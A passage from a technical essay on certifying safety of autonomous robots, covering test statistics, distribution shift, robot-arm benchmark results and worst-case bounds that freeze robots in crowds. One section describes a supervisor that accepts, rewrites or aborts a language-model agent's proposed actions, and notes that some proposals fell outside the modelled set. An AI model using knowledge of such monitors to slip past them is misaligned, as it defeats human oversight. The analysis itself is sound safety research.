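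Plain sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, most of them uneventful. DNV's answer is importance sampling, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose the assumed distribution has Room 15 closed on 2% of runs, but the tester closes it in half of her 1,000 simulated runs. Each closed run then counts for $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ of an ordinary run. If the robot enters the closed room on three of these 500 runs and makes no other mistakes, its estimated failure rate is

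$$\frac{3 \times 0.04}{1000} = 0.012\%$$

An ordinary sample of 1,000 runs would have had about 20 closures and most likely no failures at all.

DNV tried the approach on a car that follows another car and on a drone that has to stay within a band of heights. In the driving case, the testers began with a set of starting conditions that looked safe in a simplified model, then checked the set against a more realistic model. The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set, which shows how testing can find errors in the model behind a proof. In both cases, importance sampling gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling.

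*DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which concerns learned controllers for industrial processes, writes the assumed distribution down as a specification, the "deployment contract", which lists the conditions a controller must handle in production. Testers look for failures using a separate distribution that concentrates on borderline conditions, but they calculate the failure rate from situations drawn from the contract. Otherwise, the rare conditions they looked for would count too heavily. Because the assumptions are written down, a buyer can read them and object that her own plant or ward is different.

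### When the ward differs from the tests

Let $P$ be the distribution of situations in the tests and $Q$ the distribution in use. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of situations $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Assume that the robot behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests whenever it meets the same situation. The situations in which it fails form a set. The probability of that set can't be higher in use than in the tests by more than the distance, so

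$$\text{failure rate in use} \;\le\; \text{failure rate in tests} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality also holds if the robot's behaviour is partly random, because its chance of failing in any one situation still lies between zero and one.

Suppose that 95% of situations on the ward resemble the tested ones and 5% are of a kind that nobody tested, such as a corridor full of visitors. The untested situations have probability zero in the tests and 5% in use, so the distance is 5% and the 1% bound rises to about 6%. If we assume that the robot fails in every untested situation, an exact calculation gives $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.95\%$. If it failed in half of them, the bound would be 3.45%, but the engineer cannot tell from the tests which figure to use.

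More testing of the same kind hardly helps:

| Clean test runs | Bound if use matches the tests | Bound if 5% of situations are untested | Bound if 20% are untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 20.01% |

After a few hundred runs, an engineer gains much more by finding out what the tests left out than by repeating them.

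The distance can also grow without any new kind of event. The robot described earlier never checks whether Room 15 is closed. If closures rise from 2% of runs in the tests to 7% in use, the distance is 5% and the robot's failure rate rises by exactly 5 percentage points. The bound therefore can't be tightened without knowing more about the robot or the change.

The bound can also be too pessimistic to be useful. If somebody moves the robot's camera by a few centimetres, every image it takes on the ward differs from every image in the tests. The distance measured on images is then 1 and the bound is 100%, even if the robot still works perfectly well.

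Vincent and colleagues work out how much the confidence in their bounds falls when reality differs from the simulator, and how to build bounds that tolerate a specified amount of shift. The engineer still has to supply that amount. She can't measure it before the robot is in use, and she has to decide separately how generous to make it.

### Robot arms with moved cameras and changed light

The bound doesn't show how badly a robot copes with a new camera angle, so researchers have to measure this by experiment. Many recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. These models are often tested on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks,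 apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A high score therefore certifies the model for a world almost identical to the one it learned in.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available models and model variants, changing one condition at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The test set contains 10,030 task variants, of which 1,599 have a changed camera view and 1,142 have changed lighting, according to the breakdown in *DIVA* (2026). Under the official rules, a model trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a newer model on the same benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

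| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Fei and colleagues) | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| ΔWAM (*ΔWAM*) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

Each category has more than 1,100 variants, so chance accounts for at most about three points in either direction, far less than most of these drops.

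A model's score on the standard tasks is a poor guide to its score when conditions change. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are three points apart on the standard tasks and 44 points apart when the camera moves. Much of OpenVLA-OFT's score with a moved camera comes from a second camera on the arm's wrist, which keeps a close view of the object even when the main camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist view completes only 16.8% of these tasks. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks using the wrist view alone.

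Many models had apparently learned where things usually are. When Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, several models did almost as well as before, but moving the target object caused a sharp drop. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A delivery robot that had learned its rounds this way might still go to Room 15 when told to skip it today.

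Newer models do better, but unevenly. ΔWAM handles new starting poses almost perfectly, yet it handles changed layouts worse than OpenVLA-OFT did a year earlier. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to what it observes instead of in fixed coordinates. The model completes 98.3% of tasks under changed lighting and 82.1% under changed layouts, but only 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% from a new starting pose. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than two points to changes in lighting, background or noise, but drops from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model that tolerates one kind of shift will tolerate another.

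Performance also seems to drop more on longer and more varied tasks. Across all the perturbations, the model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) loses 21.9 points on LIBERO's long tasks and 23.0 on the group that requires it to distinguish goals, compared with 16.4 and 14.9 on the two groups that mainly vary positions and objects.

Measurements like these can replace the pessimistic part of the total-variation bound. OpenVLA-OFT fails on 2.9% of unchanged tasks and 40.3% of those with a moved camera. If the camera were out of place on 5% of runs, in the same ways as in the benchmark, the overall failure rate would be about 4.8%, compared with 7.9% from the general bound. But a camera that is knocked out of place usually stays there until someone notices, and the relevant failure rate for those runs is 40.3%.

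### Failed tasks and harmed people

All of these percentages measure task success. *SimpleMemVLA* explains that the simulator checks whether the objects end up where they should be. An arm that freezes when the light changes fails the task without hurting anyone, and an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the basket can still succeed. A fall from 97% to 60% therefore doesn't mean that the robot causes harm on 37% of runs, and the rate of harm could be much lower. But an arm that closes on air has not detected the error, and it moves with its usual speed and force towards a place where a person's hand might now be.

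*ROBOGATE* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It proposes an approval test in which a grasping robot must meet five thresholds. The robot must succeed in at least 92% of grasps, drop no more than 3% of objects, have no collisions, and stay within limits on missed grasps and time taken. By the earlier arithmetic, a robot that meets the collision threshold over 300 runs could still have a collision rate of 1%.

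None of these tests includes a room the robot is forbidden to enter, so they don't measure operational safety in the sense used here. They are relevant because a runtime check on the ODD also depends on cameras and learned models, which the same changes can disrupt. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system stays within its operational limits when conditions change.

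### Reweighting, wider margins and retesting

Defenders of certification in advance have several ways to repair a guarantee after a shift, each of which needs an assumption of its own.

**Reweighting** uses the same arithmetic as importance sampling. If Room 15 was closed on 2% of test runs but is closed on 7% of runs in use, the engineer weights each test run with the room closed by 3.5 and each one with it open by about 0.95, then recalculates the failure rate. She needs to know both percentages, and the tests must include every kind of situation that occurs in use, because an untested situation, such as a fire drill, has no results to reweight.

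*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes an electricity grid whose operators don't know the ratio between past and present conditions. A fast model predicts which equipment failures would be harmless, so that operators can skip the full calculation for those. But the controller affects the state of the grid, so using it changes the conditions that the model was calibrated for. A hospital robot could have a similar effect. Once it works well, nurses might send it on more errands or start leaving beds where it used to wait, and no records from before its arrival would show this.

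**Shift-robust conformal prediction** widens a safety margin in advance. Suppose a robot predicts where people in a corridor will be, and an engineer has recorded 199 prediction errors. She sorts them and uses the 180th smallest as her margin. If the next error comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it has at least a $180/200 = 90\%$ chance of falling within the margin. Li and colleagues say monitors based on conformal prediction typically make this assumption of no distributional shift, and note that engineers can test it.

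To keep the 90% despite a total-variation distance of up to 5%, the engineer can calibrate for 95% and take the 190th smallest error, so that the extra 5% absorbs the shift. For a distance of 10% she would need the 200th smallest error, but she has only 199. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the shifted 10% could lie beyond any margin. The method therefore replaces the assumption of no shift with an assumed limit on the shift. Bensalem and colleagues consider robust conformal methods promising for their own operational check. That check waits for sensor data, but they admit that its verdicts may still become unreliable when the world-state estimates drift away from the distribution behind the approved ODD.

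Some methods adjust the threshold during use as errors come in, but in the grid study neither a fixed nor an adaptive threshold kept its guarantee as the load moved away from its historical level. The study's proposed remedy is **retesting**, in which operators calibrate on a fresh sample from current conditions instead of modeling the shift. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) likewise certifies a controller on starting states drawn from the distribution it will meet in deployment. If $k$ of $N$ runs enter a forbidden state, its theorem describes the probability of a safe run by a $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution. For 300 runs with no failures, this gives the same 1% limit on the probability of failure, at 95% confidence, as before.

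Retesting works only if conditions stay as they were during the fresh sample and someone can collect that sample safely. Grid operators can run the full calculation on a computer without endangering anyone, but a robot has to drive on the real ward, perhaps with a nurse beside it ready to press the stop button. At 40 trips a day, 300 runs take a week and a half at most, so the certificate describes the ward as it was last week. That is far better than a certificate describing a simulator. Approval rules that pair an ODD with monitoring are based on similar reasoning.

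Retesting also gives up part of the original position, because some of the evidence now comes after use begins. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) go further in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a research agenda that grew out of a workshop. They describe tests and proofs as partial guarantees under limited assumptions that real use may violate, and they want monitoring results to feed back into both. They do not think a manufacturer can certify reliability once and for all.

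### Whether an average deserves the name

A failure rate calculated before use is an average over the worlds that the engineer expects. If $\pi(w)$ is the probability she gives to world $w$ and $r(w)$ is the robot's failure rate in that world, the average is

$$\bar r = \sum_w \pi(w)\, r(w)$$

Bensalem and colleagues do not accept such a figure as a certificate of operational safety. In the looser sense common among technical authors, a certificate needs only a justified claim, so whether the figure qualifies depends on where $\pi$ comes from. If the engineer counted closures in two years of ward records, she has evidence that an auditor can check and that new records can refute, and the figure deserves to be called a certificate of a failure rate. If she guessed $\pi$, it does not, because the same calculation then shows only what the failure rate would be if her guess were right.

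Even a well-founded average can mislead the person who relies on it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives an example from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded behaviour. Its method issues a certificate only when the data pass a statistical test, and a theorem limits false certificates to 10% of all attempts. The worst rate in the experiments was 7.8%. But users see only the certificates that are issued. On some tasks the method issued certificates in fewer than 5% of attempts, and nearly all of those certificates were false. For example, if 1,000 attempts produced 40 certificates and 38 were false, the false ones would be 3.8% of all attempts but 95% of the certificates issued.

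The patient in Room 15 is in a similar position to those users. The 2% failure rate of the robot that ignores closures is correct as an average, but the rate is 100% for a patient undergoing a procedure. The average supports a decision about the whole ward, such as whether to buy the robot, but Bensalem and colleagues are right on the narrower point that it can't justify entering Room 15 this afternoon.

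The engineer can make the certificate more informative by reporting each kind of world separately. Suppose she makes 300 clean runs, in which the robot stayed out, with Room 15 open and another 300 with it closed. She then has a 1% bound on the failure rate in each case, each at 95% confidence. However often staff close the room, the average failure rate can't be higher than the larger of the two bounds, so she no longer needs to assume a closure frequency.

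Robot benchmarks already report results in this form. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol, with 200 runs for each combination of task group and perturbation. If a combination has no failures, 200 runs support an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. But the number of runs needed rises quickly as more features of the world vary. Ten yes-or-no features of a ward, such as whether the lights are dimmed or a bed stands in the corridor, give 1,024 worlds, and 300 runs in each would take 307,200 runs.

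## The case for covering every possible world, and when it leaves no useful action

An engineer who tests each kind of world separately does not need to know how often each one occurs, but the number of runs soon becomes unmanageable. She does not need those frequencies for a worst-case bound either, because it is proved for every admitted world, including those she thinks will never occur.

Let $r(w)$ again be the robot's failure rate in world $w$. If it is zero throughout the admitted set $W$, then

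$$\sum_{w \in W} \pi(w)\, r(w) = 0$$

whatever the probabilities $\pi(w)$ are. The engineer can be completely wrong about them, or have no opinion. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from Room 15 altogether. Staff may close the room on 2% of runs or on 70%, and the robot still never enters a closed room. If the ward leaves the admitted set on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs, the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, however much the frequencies have changed inside the set.

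The proof also doesn't require some of the conditions that test statistics do. Runs don't have to be independent, so it doesn't matter if closures come in clusters. A hospital that picks the best of 20 robots, each with such a proof, doesn't need to correct for having compared them. The guarantee holds even if a visitor jumps in front of the robot on purpose, an event nobody has a probability for, as long as the set includes his movements. Unlike an average failure rate, it covers each patient individually, including one having a procedure in Room 15. All of this depends on the real robot and ward matching the model used in the proof.

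Bensalem and colleagues don't dispute that such bounds can be true, but they object that the bounds block useful action. They apply this objection to motion as well as to the ODD. In Desideratum 3, they describe a worst-case envelope for the robot's trajectory as "too conservative for practical deployment". Motion is a good test of the objection because the bound takes only school physics.

### Keeping clear of a walking person

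A robot drives towards a person at speed $v$. In the worst case, she starts walking straight at it, at her top speed $h$, just after its last measurement. The robot needs a reaction time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $b$ (written $\tau$ and $a$ in the earlier stopping formula), so it comes to rest after $t + v/b$ seconds. Meanwhile she covers $h(t + v/b)$ and the robot covers its stopping distance. The robot will have stopped before they meet if the distance $D$ between them satisfies

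$$D \ge h\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right) + vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Take $h = 1.6$ m/s, a brisk walk, as another illustrative value. At its full speed of 1.5 m/s, the hospital robot then needs

$$1.6 \times (0.2 + 0.5) + 0.3 + 0.375 = 1.795 \text{ m}$$

or about 1.8 m. More than 60% of this is the distance that the person walks. With the gentler braking of 1.7 m/s² mentioned earlier, the robot would need about 2.7 m.

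The same inequality gives the highest safe speed for a measured distance:

$$v_{\max} = -(bt + h) + \sqrt{(bt+h)^2 + 2b(D - ht)}$$

| Distance to the person | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.32 m or less | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.79 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 m/s |
| 1.8 m or more | 1.5 m/s (the robot's full speed) |

This bound covers everyone who walks at up to 1.6 m/s, in any direction and for any reason, and it still lets the robot work. The robot slows near people and stops only when someone is very close. The bound doesn't cover a nurse running at 3 m/s, for whom the robot would need about 2.8 m of clearance at full speed. It also can't prevent a person from walking into a stopped robot.

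Factories use the same idea. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, incorporates an older specification for robots that work alongside people. The standard lists three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Speed and separation monitoring corresponds to the table above.

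A hospital can't rely on these rules alone, however. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical and healthcare robots, service robots accessible to the public, and mobile platforms. Part 2, which sets requirements for industrial robot applications and cells, also excludes medical and healthcare uses. The manufacturer of a delivery robot can use the industrial method, but it has to make its own case that the method is adequate on a ward.

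### When the person could be anywhere

The table is useful only if the engineer knows $D$. Before the robot leaves its charger, nobody knows whether a patient will be standing just behind the first corner. If she must fix the robot's speed for the whole errand in advance and cover every place where a person might be, she has to allow for a distance of zero, at which no positive speed is safe. Any distance up to $ht = 0.32$ m also rules out all movement, because the person can reach the robot before it begins to brake.

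Bensalem and colleagues' complaint is entirely justified here. The bound rules out every action, and a better calculation wouldn't help because the engineer lacks a measurement.

She could still change the safety property. The inequality treats any contact with a moving robot as a failure. Under power and force limiting, designers accept contact but restrict how hard it can be. A light, slow robot might meet such a limit even if somebody is already touching it, so it could move without knowing where people are.

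Measuring the distance once isn't always enough either. Imagine a person in the middle of the 3 m corridor, 1.5 m from each wall, who can move at up to 1.5 m/s. After $T$ seconds she may be anywhere within $1.5T$ metres of where she started. Treating her as a point, the strip along each wall that is certain to be free has width

$$1.5 - 1.5T$$

The robot needs 0.5 m of width, so the strip is too narrow after about 0.67 s. From 3 m away, the robot takes two seconds to draw level with her, and by then she could have reached either wall. So no path past her is safe in every admitted world, although she may be reading a notice and not intend to move.

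But a robot that keeps measuring can get past her. It drives along one wall, which leaves at least $1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$ m between it and her as long as she stays in the middle. According to the table, it can pass her at 0.79 m/s. If she steps towards it, its permitted speed falls, and it stops before she reaches it. Allowing 0.25 m for half the width of her body reduces the gap to 0.75 m and the permitted speed to about 0.52 m/s.

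Both calculations assume that the person may act in the worst possible way. They give opposite answers because the first requires a complete path that is safe whatever she does, while the second lets the robot follow a feedback policy and requires only that it can always still stop.

### One action for every world that looks the same

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove a general criterion for when a safe choice exists. They study software agents in which a language model proposes an action, such as updating a record, and a supervising program accepts, rewrites, delays or aborts it. The mathematics also applies to a robot whose planner proposes entering a room.

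Let $C$ be a set of acceptable states that the system should never leave. When the model proposes action $a$ and the supervisor observes $y$, several states in $C$ may be consistent with what it has seen. Call this set $C_{y,a}$. For each state $x$ in it, let $S_C(x,a)$ be the set of responses that the supervisor can carry out in $x$ and that keep the system in $C$ whatever disturbance follows. According to Zhong and Zhu's Lemma 1, a rule based only on $y$ and $a$ can keep the system in $C$ forever exactly when each combination of $y$ and $a$ that can occur in $C$ has at least one response $u$ with

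$$u \in S_C(x,a) \quad \text{for all } x \in C_{y,a}$$

In words, all the states that the supervisor can't tell apart must have a safe response in common.

If a common safe response always exists, the supervisor can choose it at each step, and the system stays in $C$. Conversely, a rule that depends only on $y$ and $a$ must give the same response in every state of $C_{y,a}$. If the rule keeps the system in $C$, that response must be safe in all of those states.

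The lemma assumes a finite number of states and a supervisor without memory. For a supervisor with memory, Zhong and Zhu replace the current observation with the set of states that fit its whole record so far, and again require one response that is safe in all of them. Memory can help because the record may rule out states that fit the current observation.

Adding a world to the admitted set can therefore remove safe actions but never create one. A single extra world can leave no safe action at all. If corridors A and B are safe in one world, B and C in a second, and A and C in a third, then any two of these worlds share a safe corridor, but no corridor is safe in all three.

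#### Only waiting survives

Suppose staff have closed either Room 15 or Room 16, and the robot can't tell which. Its errand is to collect a sample from the open room.

| Action | Room 15 closed | Room 16 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Room 15 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Enter Room 16 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Wait in the corridor | Safe | Safe |

Waiting is the only common safe action, so the robot can obey its worst-case bound indefinitely without ever collecting the sample.

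Zhong and Zhu produced the same situation with real language models. Their agents had to complete a series of updates through a supervisor. The supervisor normally received data showing which backend (the server behind the tool) was authoritative. They ran 450 episodes with these data and 450 without. In 428 episodes of each set, the language model made only proposals that the mathematical model allowed for. The supervisor had no safety violations in any of these episodes. It completed and verified all 428 with the data but none without, because holding the update back was the only response that was safe for every possible backend.

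These two supervisors would rate equally under a certificate that covers only safety. Zhong and Zhu therefore define two guarantees. The first is that the system can stay within acceptable states indefinitely. The second is that it will also reach a verified goal within a stated number of steps, whatever happens. The supervisor with full information needed at most $2L$ steps for $L$ updates. The supervisor without the data had only the first guarantee.

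"Worst case" always means the worst case in a stated set. In the remaining 22 episodes in each group (almost 5%), the language model made a proposal outside that set, so the guarantee didn't apply.

#### Nothing survives

Waiting isn't always safe. A robot may be in the corridor between two facing doors when staff are about to wheel out a bed in an emergency. The bed and the people around it need 2 m of clear width. The robot can't tell which door the staff will use, and it has no time to drive clear of both.

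| Action | Bed comes from the left | Bed comes from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Move to the left wall | Unsafe | Safe |
| Move to the right wall | Safe | Unsafe |

The robot leaves only 1.25 m on either side if it is in the middle, and it blocks a door if it is against either wall. No action is safe in both worlds, so no rule can guarantee safety from this position.

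The engineer then has to keep the robot from getting there. The standard procedure, which Zhong and Zhu also use, starts with all acceptable states. It deletes every state from which no response is certain to keep the system within the remaining states, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. In the corridor, the first pass deletes the stretch between the doors. The second pass keeps the position just before the doors because the robot can safely wait there, though it may no longer drive on. The robot is therefore always safe but never gets past the doors.

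The hospital could avoid this by giving the robot another action, such as pulling into a parking bay between the doors, where it would be out of the way in both cases. An alarm that sounds early enough for the robot to drive clear would also work.

Covering too much can also rule out a guarantee for a system that would never have failed. Zhong and Zhu construct an example with two safe states, 0 and 1, and two proposals, $a_L$ and $a_R$. Proposal $a_L$ is safe only in state 0, and $a_R$ only in state 1. The supervisor has only one available response, so it can't block a proposal. The language model's proposal depends on its history. An agent that starts in state 0 with a history that leads only to $a_L$ stays safe forever.

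An engineer now simplifies the model by dropping the history and allowing both proposals in both states. The model still includes everything that could happen, but she must also cover $a_R$ in state 0, where the agent would never propose it. Both states then fail the test, so she can certify neither.

Similarly, cleaners on a ward might leave trolleys along the left wall in the mornings, and caterers might leave theirs along the right wall at noon. If an engineer assumes that either kind of trolley could be there at any time of day, she must also cover a case that never occurs, in which trolleys line both walls and may leave no room for the robot.

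### Robots that freeze in crowds

Researchers who build robots for crowded places have met this kind of blocking in practice. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a Caltech doctoral thesis, describes the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists. According to *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020), Trautman and Krause first explained the problem in 2010, and several other groups have since reproduced it.

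One explanation is that the robot's predictions are too vague. A common method of the time predicted each pedestrian separately with a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating motion from noisy measurements. It assumed that people walk at constant velocity, apart from random accelerations. If $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of a person's predicted position and velocity $k$ steps ahead, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, then

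$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A\Sigma_k A^\top + F W F^\top$$

The matrix $A$ carries the motion forward one step, and the last term adds the effect of the random accelerations. A new measurement would reduce the uncertainty, but there are no measurements of the future. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains how overly conservative predictions for all the people nearby can together block every movement. This is a statistical version of the growing circle around the person in the corridor.

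Trautman argues that better predictions wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even a planner that knew exactly where everyone would walk would find no gap in a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder. As more people cross a fixed area, their paths use up the free space, and the cost of the robot's best remaining path rises without limit. The argument is a little loose, since an extra person far from the robot's route need not raise the cost. But the conclusion is plausible for a dense crowd, and uncertainty about people's paths would only make a usable path harder to find.

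Trautman attributes the problem to software that doesn't account for how people make way for one another. In his recordings, a group walking abreast spreads out to let an oncoming person through. A robot that models the group as a moving wall won't predict the gap that would open if it approached.

His remedy is a model called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, in this case over the paths that a person might take. The model starts with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot, then multiplies them by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

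$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two agents, $s$ sets how much room they keep, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and drops to between 0.1 and 0.01 when they are at the same point, so combinations of paths with near-collisions become very improbable. The software looks for the most probable combination of everyone's paths, and the robot follows its own path in that combination.

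Trautman considered a simpler model in which people always give way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot too aggressive and possibly dangerous. In his own model, the robot and the people adjust to each other.

### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman tested these ideas in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s had to cross six metres of floor among diners who had no instructions beyond signs announcing the robot. Overhead cameras tracked the diners. Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. He counted such runs as unsafe. He collected 488 runs in all:

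| Method | How it deals with people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | Predicts each person separately | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| IGP | Expects people and robot to make way for each other | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Multi-goal IGP | Also considers where each person may be heading | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive planner | Looks half a second ahead, then slows down or waits | 80 | Made no progress above 0.55 people/m² |
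| Human drivers | Steer the robot by remote control | 85 | None, by the rules of the test |

The noncooperative planner was unsafe on more than half its runs once there were 0.3 people per square metre, while multi-goal IGP was unsafe on fewer than 30% up to a density of 0.65. Above 0.8, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both planners nearly always failed. The basic IGP model was less than half as likely to be unsafe as the noncooperative planner, even though it used cruder predictions of individual people, which supports Trautman's diagnosis.

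The noncooperative planner's 63% isn't evidence that worst-case bounds are dangerous. That planner chose the best available path even when every path was bad. It often sent the robot along the walls to get around the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. A worst-case bound would have stopped the robot instead. The result also depends partly on the room, since an open square has no walls.

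The reactive planner came closest to a worst-case rule. It chose the fastest speed at which the calculated probability of a collision was below 30%, and stood still if no speed met that limit. Even with this lenient limit, the robot hardly moved in a dense crowd and in effect waited for the crowd to thin out.

A rough calculation suggests that a true worst-case rule would have been even stricter. The robot took about half a second to stop from full speed. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m and the robot covers at most 0.15 m, so the robot could drive at full speed only when nobody was within 0.95 m. At 0.55 people per square metre, a circle of that radius contains 1.6 people on average.

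The study could be biased, because Trautman had developed the two cooperative methods himself and also decided when to stop the robot. He acknowledges that his presence a few metres away probably influenced the crowd. He tried to behave the same way on every run and hoped that the large number of runs would even out any bias, but more runs can't remove a bias that favours one method. Still, only a very large bias would account for the difference between 63% and 19%.

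### Relying on people to make way

The cooperative planners got through the crowd by treating as improbable the worlds in which people keep walking as if the robot weren't there. A worst-case bound has to include these worlds. They matter more on a hospital ward than in a university dining hall, because a patient may be confused, have poor eyesight or be unable to step aside.

If a person keeps approaching without making way, the measurements eventually outweigh the initial expectation of Trautman's software that people will cooperate, and the robot goes around the person. But even the better of his two cooperative planners needed an emergency stop on about one run in five, so expecting people to cooperate does not guarantee safety.

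It is also easy to overestimate how readily people make way. Trautman and Patel warn that simulated pedestrians yield too easily. One of their methods had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe on 17% of runs with recorded data from a real crowd. They found the same rate on the recorded data for another group's method, which that group had reported as having no collisions in simulation. Recorded data may instead overstate the danger, since the people in a recording can't react to a robot that wasn't there.

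Other researchers have tried to reduce freezing without writing down a model of cooperation. Fan and colleagues train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and expect the controller to learn from experience how the robot and people coordinate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) combines such a controller with an explicit geometric rule, because learned controllers alone offer few guarantees.

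Their rule begins with a definition of freezing. Let $\Omega$ be the distance the robot must keep from obstacles. If the people in front of it stand within $\Omega$ of the robot and less than $2\Omega$ from their neighbours, it can't go forward without coming too close to someone. If $\Omega$ is 0.5 m, for example, people less than a metre apart would block it.

The robot tries to avoid getting into this position. It predicts where the people closing in on it will be a short time later, draws a zone around those places and turns away by the smallest angle that avoids it. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods. They don't assume that people cooperate, but they concede that a robot can hardly avoid all freezing in very dense crowds unless people do.

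The method resembles deleting the stretch between the two doors, because it keeps the robot away from places it might not be able to leave safely. But it predicts a single path for each person, based on a preferred walking speed of 1.3 m/s, so it doesn't cover a patient who suddenly turns round. The method therefore makes freezing rarer but doesn't provide a worst-case bound.

These experiments also show a limit of sensor data. The cameras in the dining hall recorded everyone's position about 20 times a second, and robots still froze. A measurement narrows down the present state of the world but doesn't determine what people will do next. Even a robot that has waited for its sensor data, as Bensalem and colleagues require, must either guard against every movement people could make or assume they won't make some of them.

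### Total, partial or no blocking

A worst-case bound limits the robot to actions that are safe in all the worlds it can't tell apart. How restrictive this is depends on which actions those are and how much of the errand they complete.

A robot is completely blocked if waiting is the only action that is safe in every possible world. This happens when it doesn't know how far away people are, or when its only task is to visit Room 15 and it can't tell whether the room is open.

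On the three-room errand, covering every possible world blocks only part of the task. A robot that must be safe whether Room 15 is open or closed always skips that room and visits Rooms 12 and 18. If staff close Room 15 on one run in fifty, 1,000 errands include 2,980 visits that the robot could safely make, and it makes 2,000 of them, or about 67%. It misses 980 visits to an open room to avoid 20 to a closed one. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the visits are for. If the nurse can check on Room 15 herself, the robot still saves her two trips out of three. But if the robot is collecting three samples that the laboratory can only use together, skipping Room 15 makes every errand useless.

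The robot may also not be blocked at all, because it doesn't need to know everything about the world. Suppose that, while at its charger, it can't tell whether the corridor lights are on full or dimmed for the night, but a speed of 0.5 m/s is slow enough for its cameras in either case. At that speed, a 60 m corridor takes two minutes instead of 40 seconds. If the errand has an hour to spare, the robot can cover both possibilities and still do everything the nurse asked.

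A worst-case bound therefore does not always block all execution under a non-trivial constraint, so Desideratum 2 is too strong. The weaker claim in Proposition 2, that such a bound blocks most executions, is true for some errands but not others.

The stronger claim does hold for a single step, such as entering Room 15. Moses's principle implies that a robot under a worst-case bound must stay out until it finds out that the room is open.

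## The case for proving a rule in advance and applying it to sensor data

Months ahead, an engineer can set a rule that the robot enters Room 15 if the ward's door register lists it as open and stays out otherwise, even though she cannot know whether the room will be open on a given afternoon. She can also prove in advance that the robot will never enter a closed room if the register is correct. Waiting for the sensor data would not make that proof any stronger.

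Bensalem and colleagues leave this possibility out of Desideratum 2, where the only alternatives to waiting are to assume a world or to use a worst-case bound that blocks useful action. The engineer covered both worlds with a rule instead of a fixed plan, so she didn't have to assume anything about the room, and her robot still visits it whenever it is open.

### Choosing an action or choosing a rule

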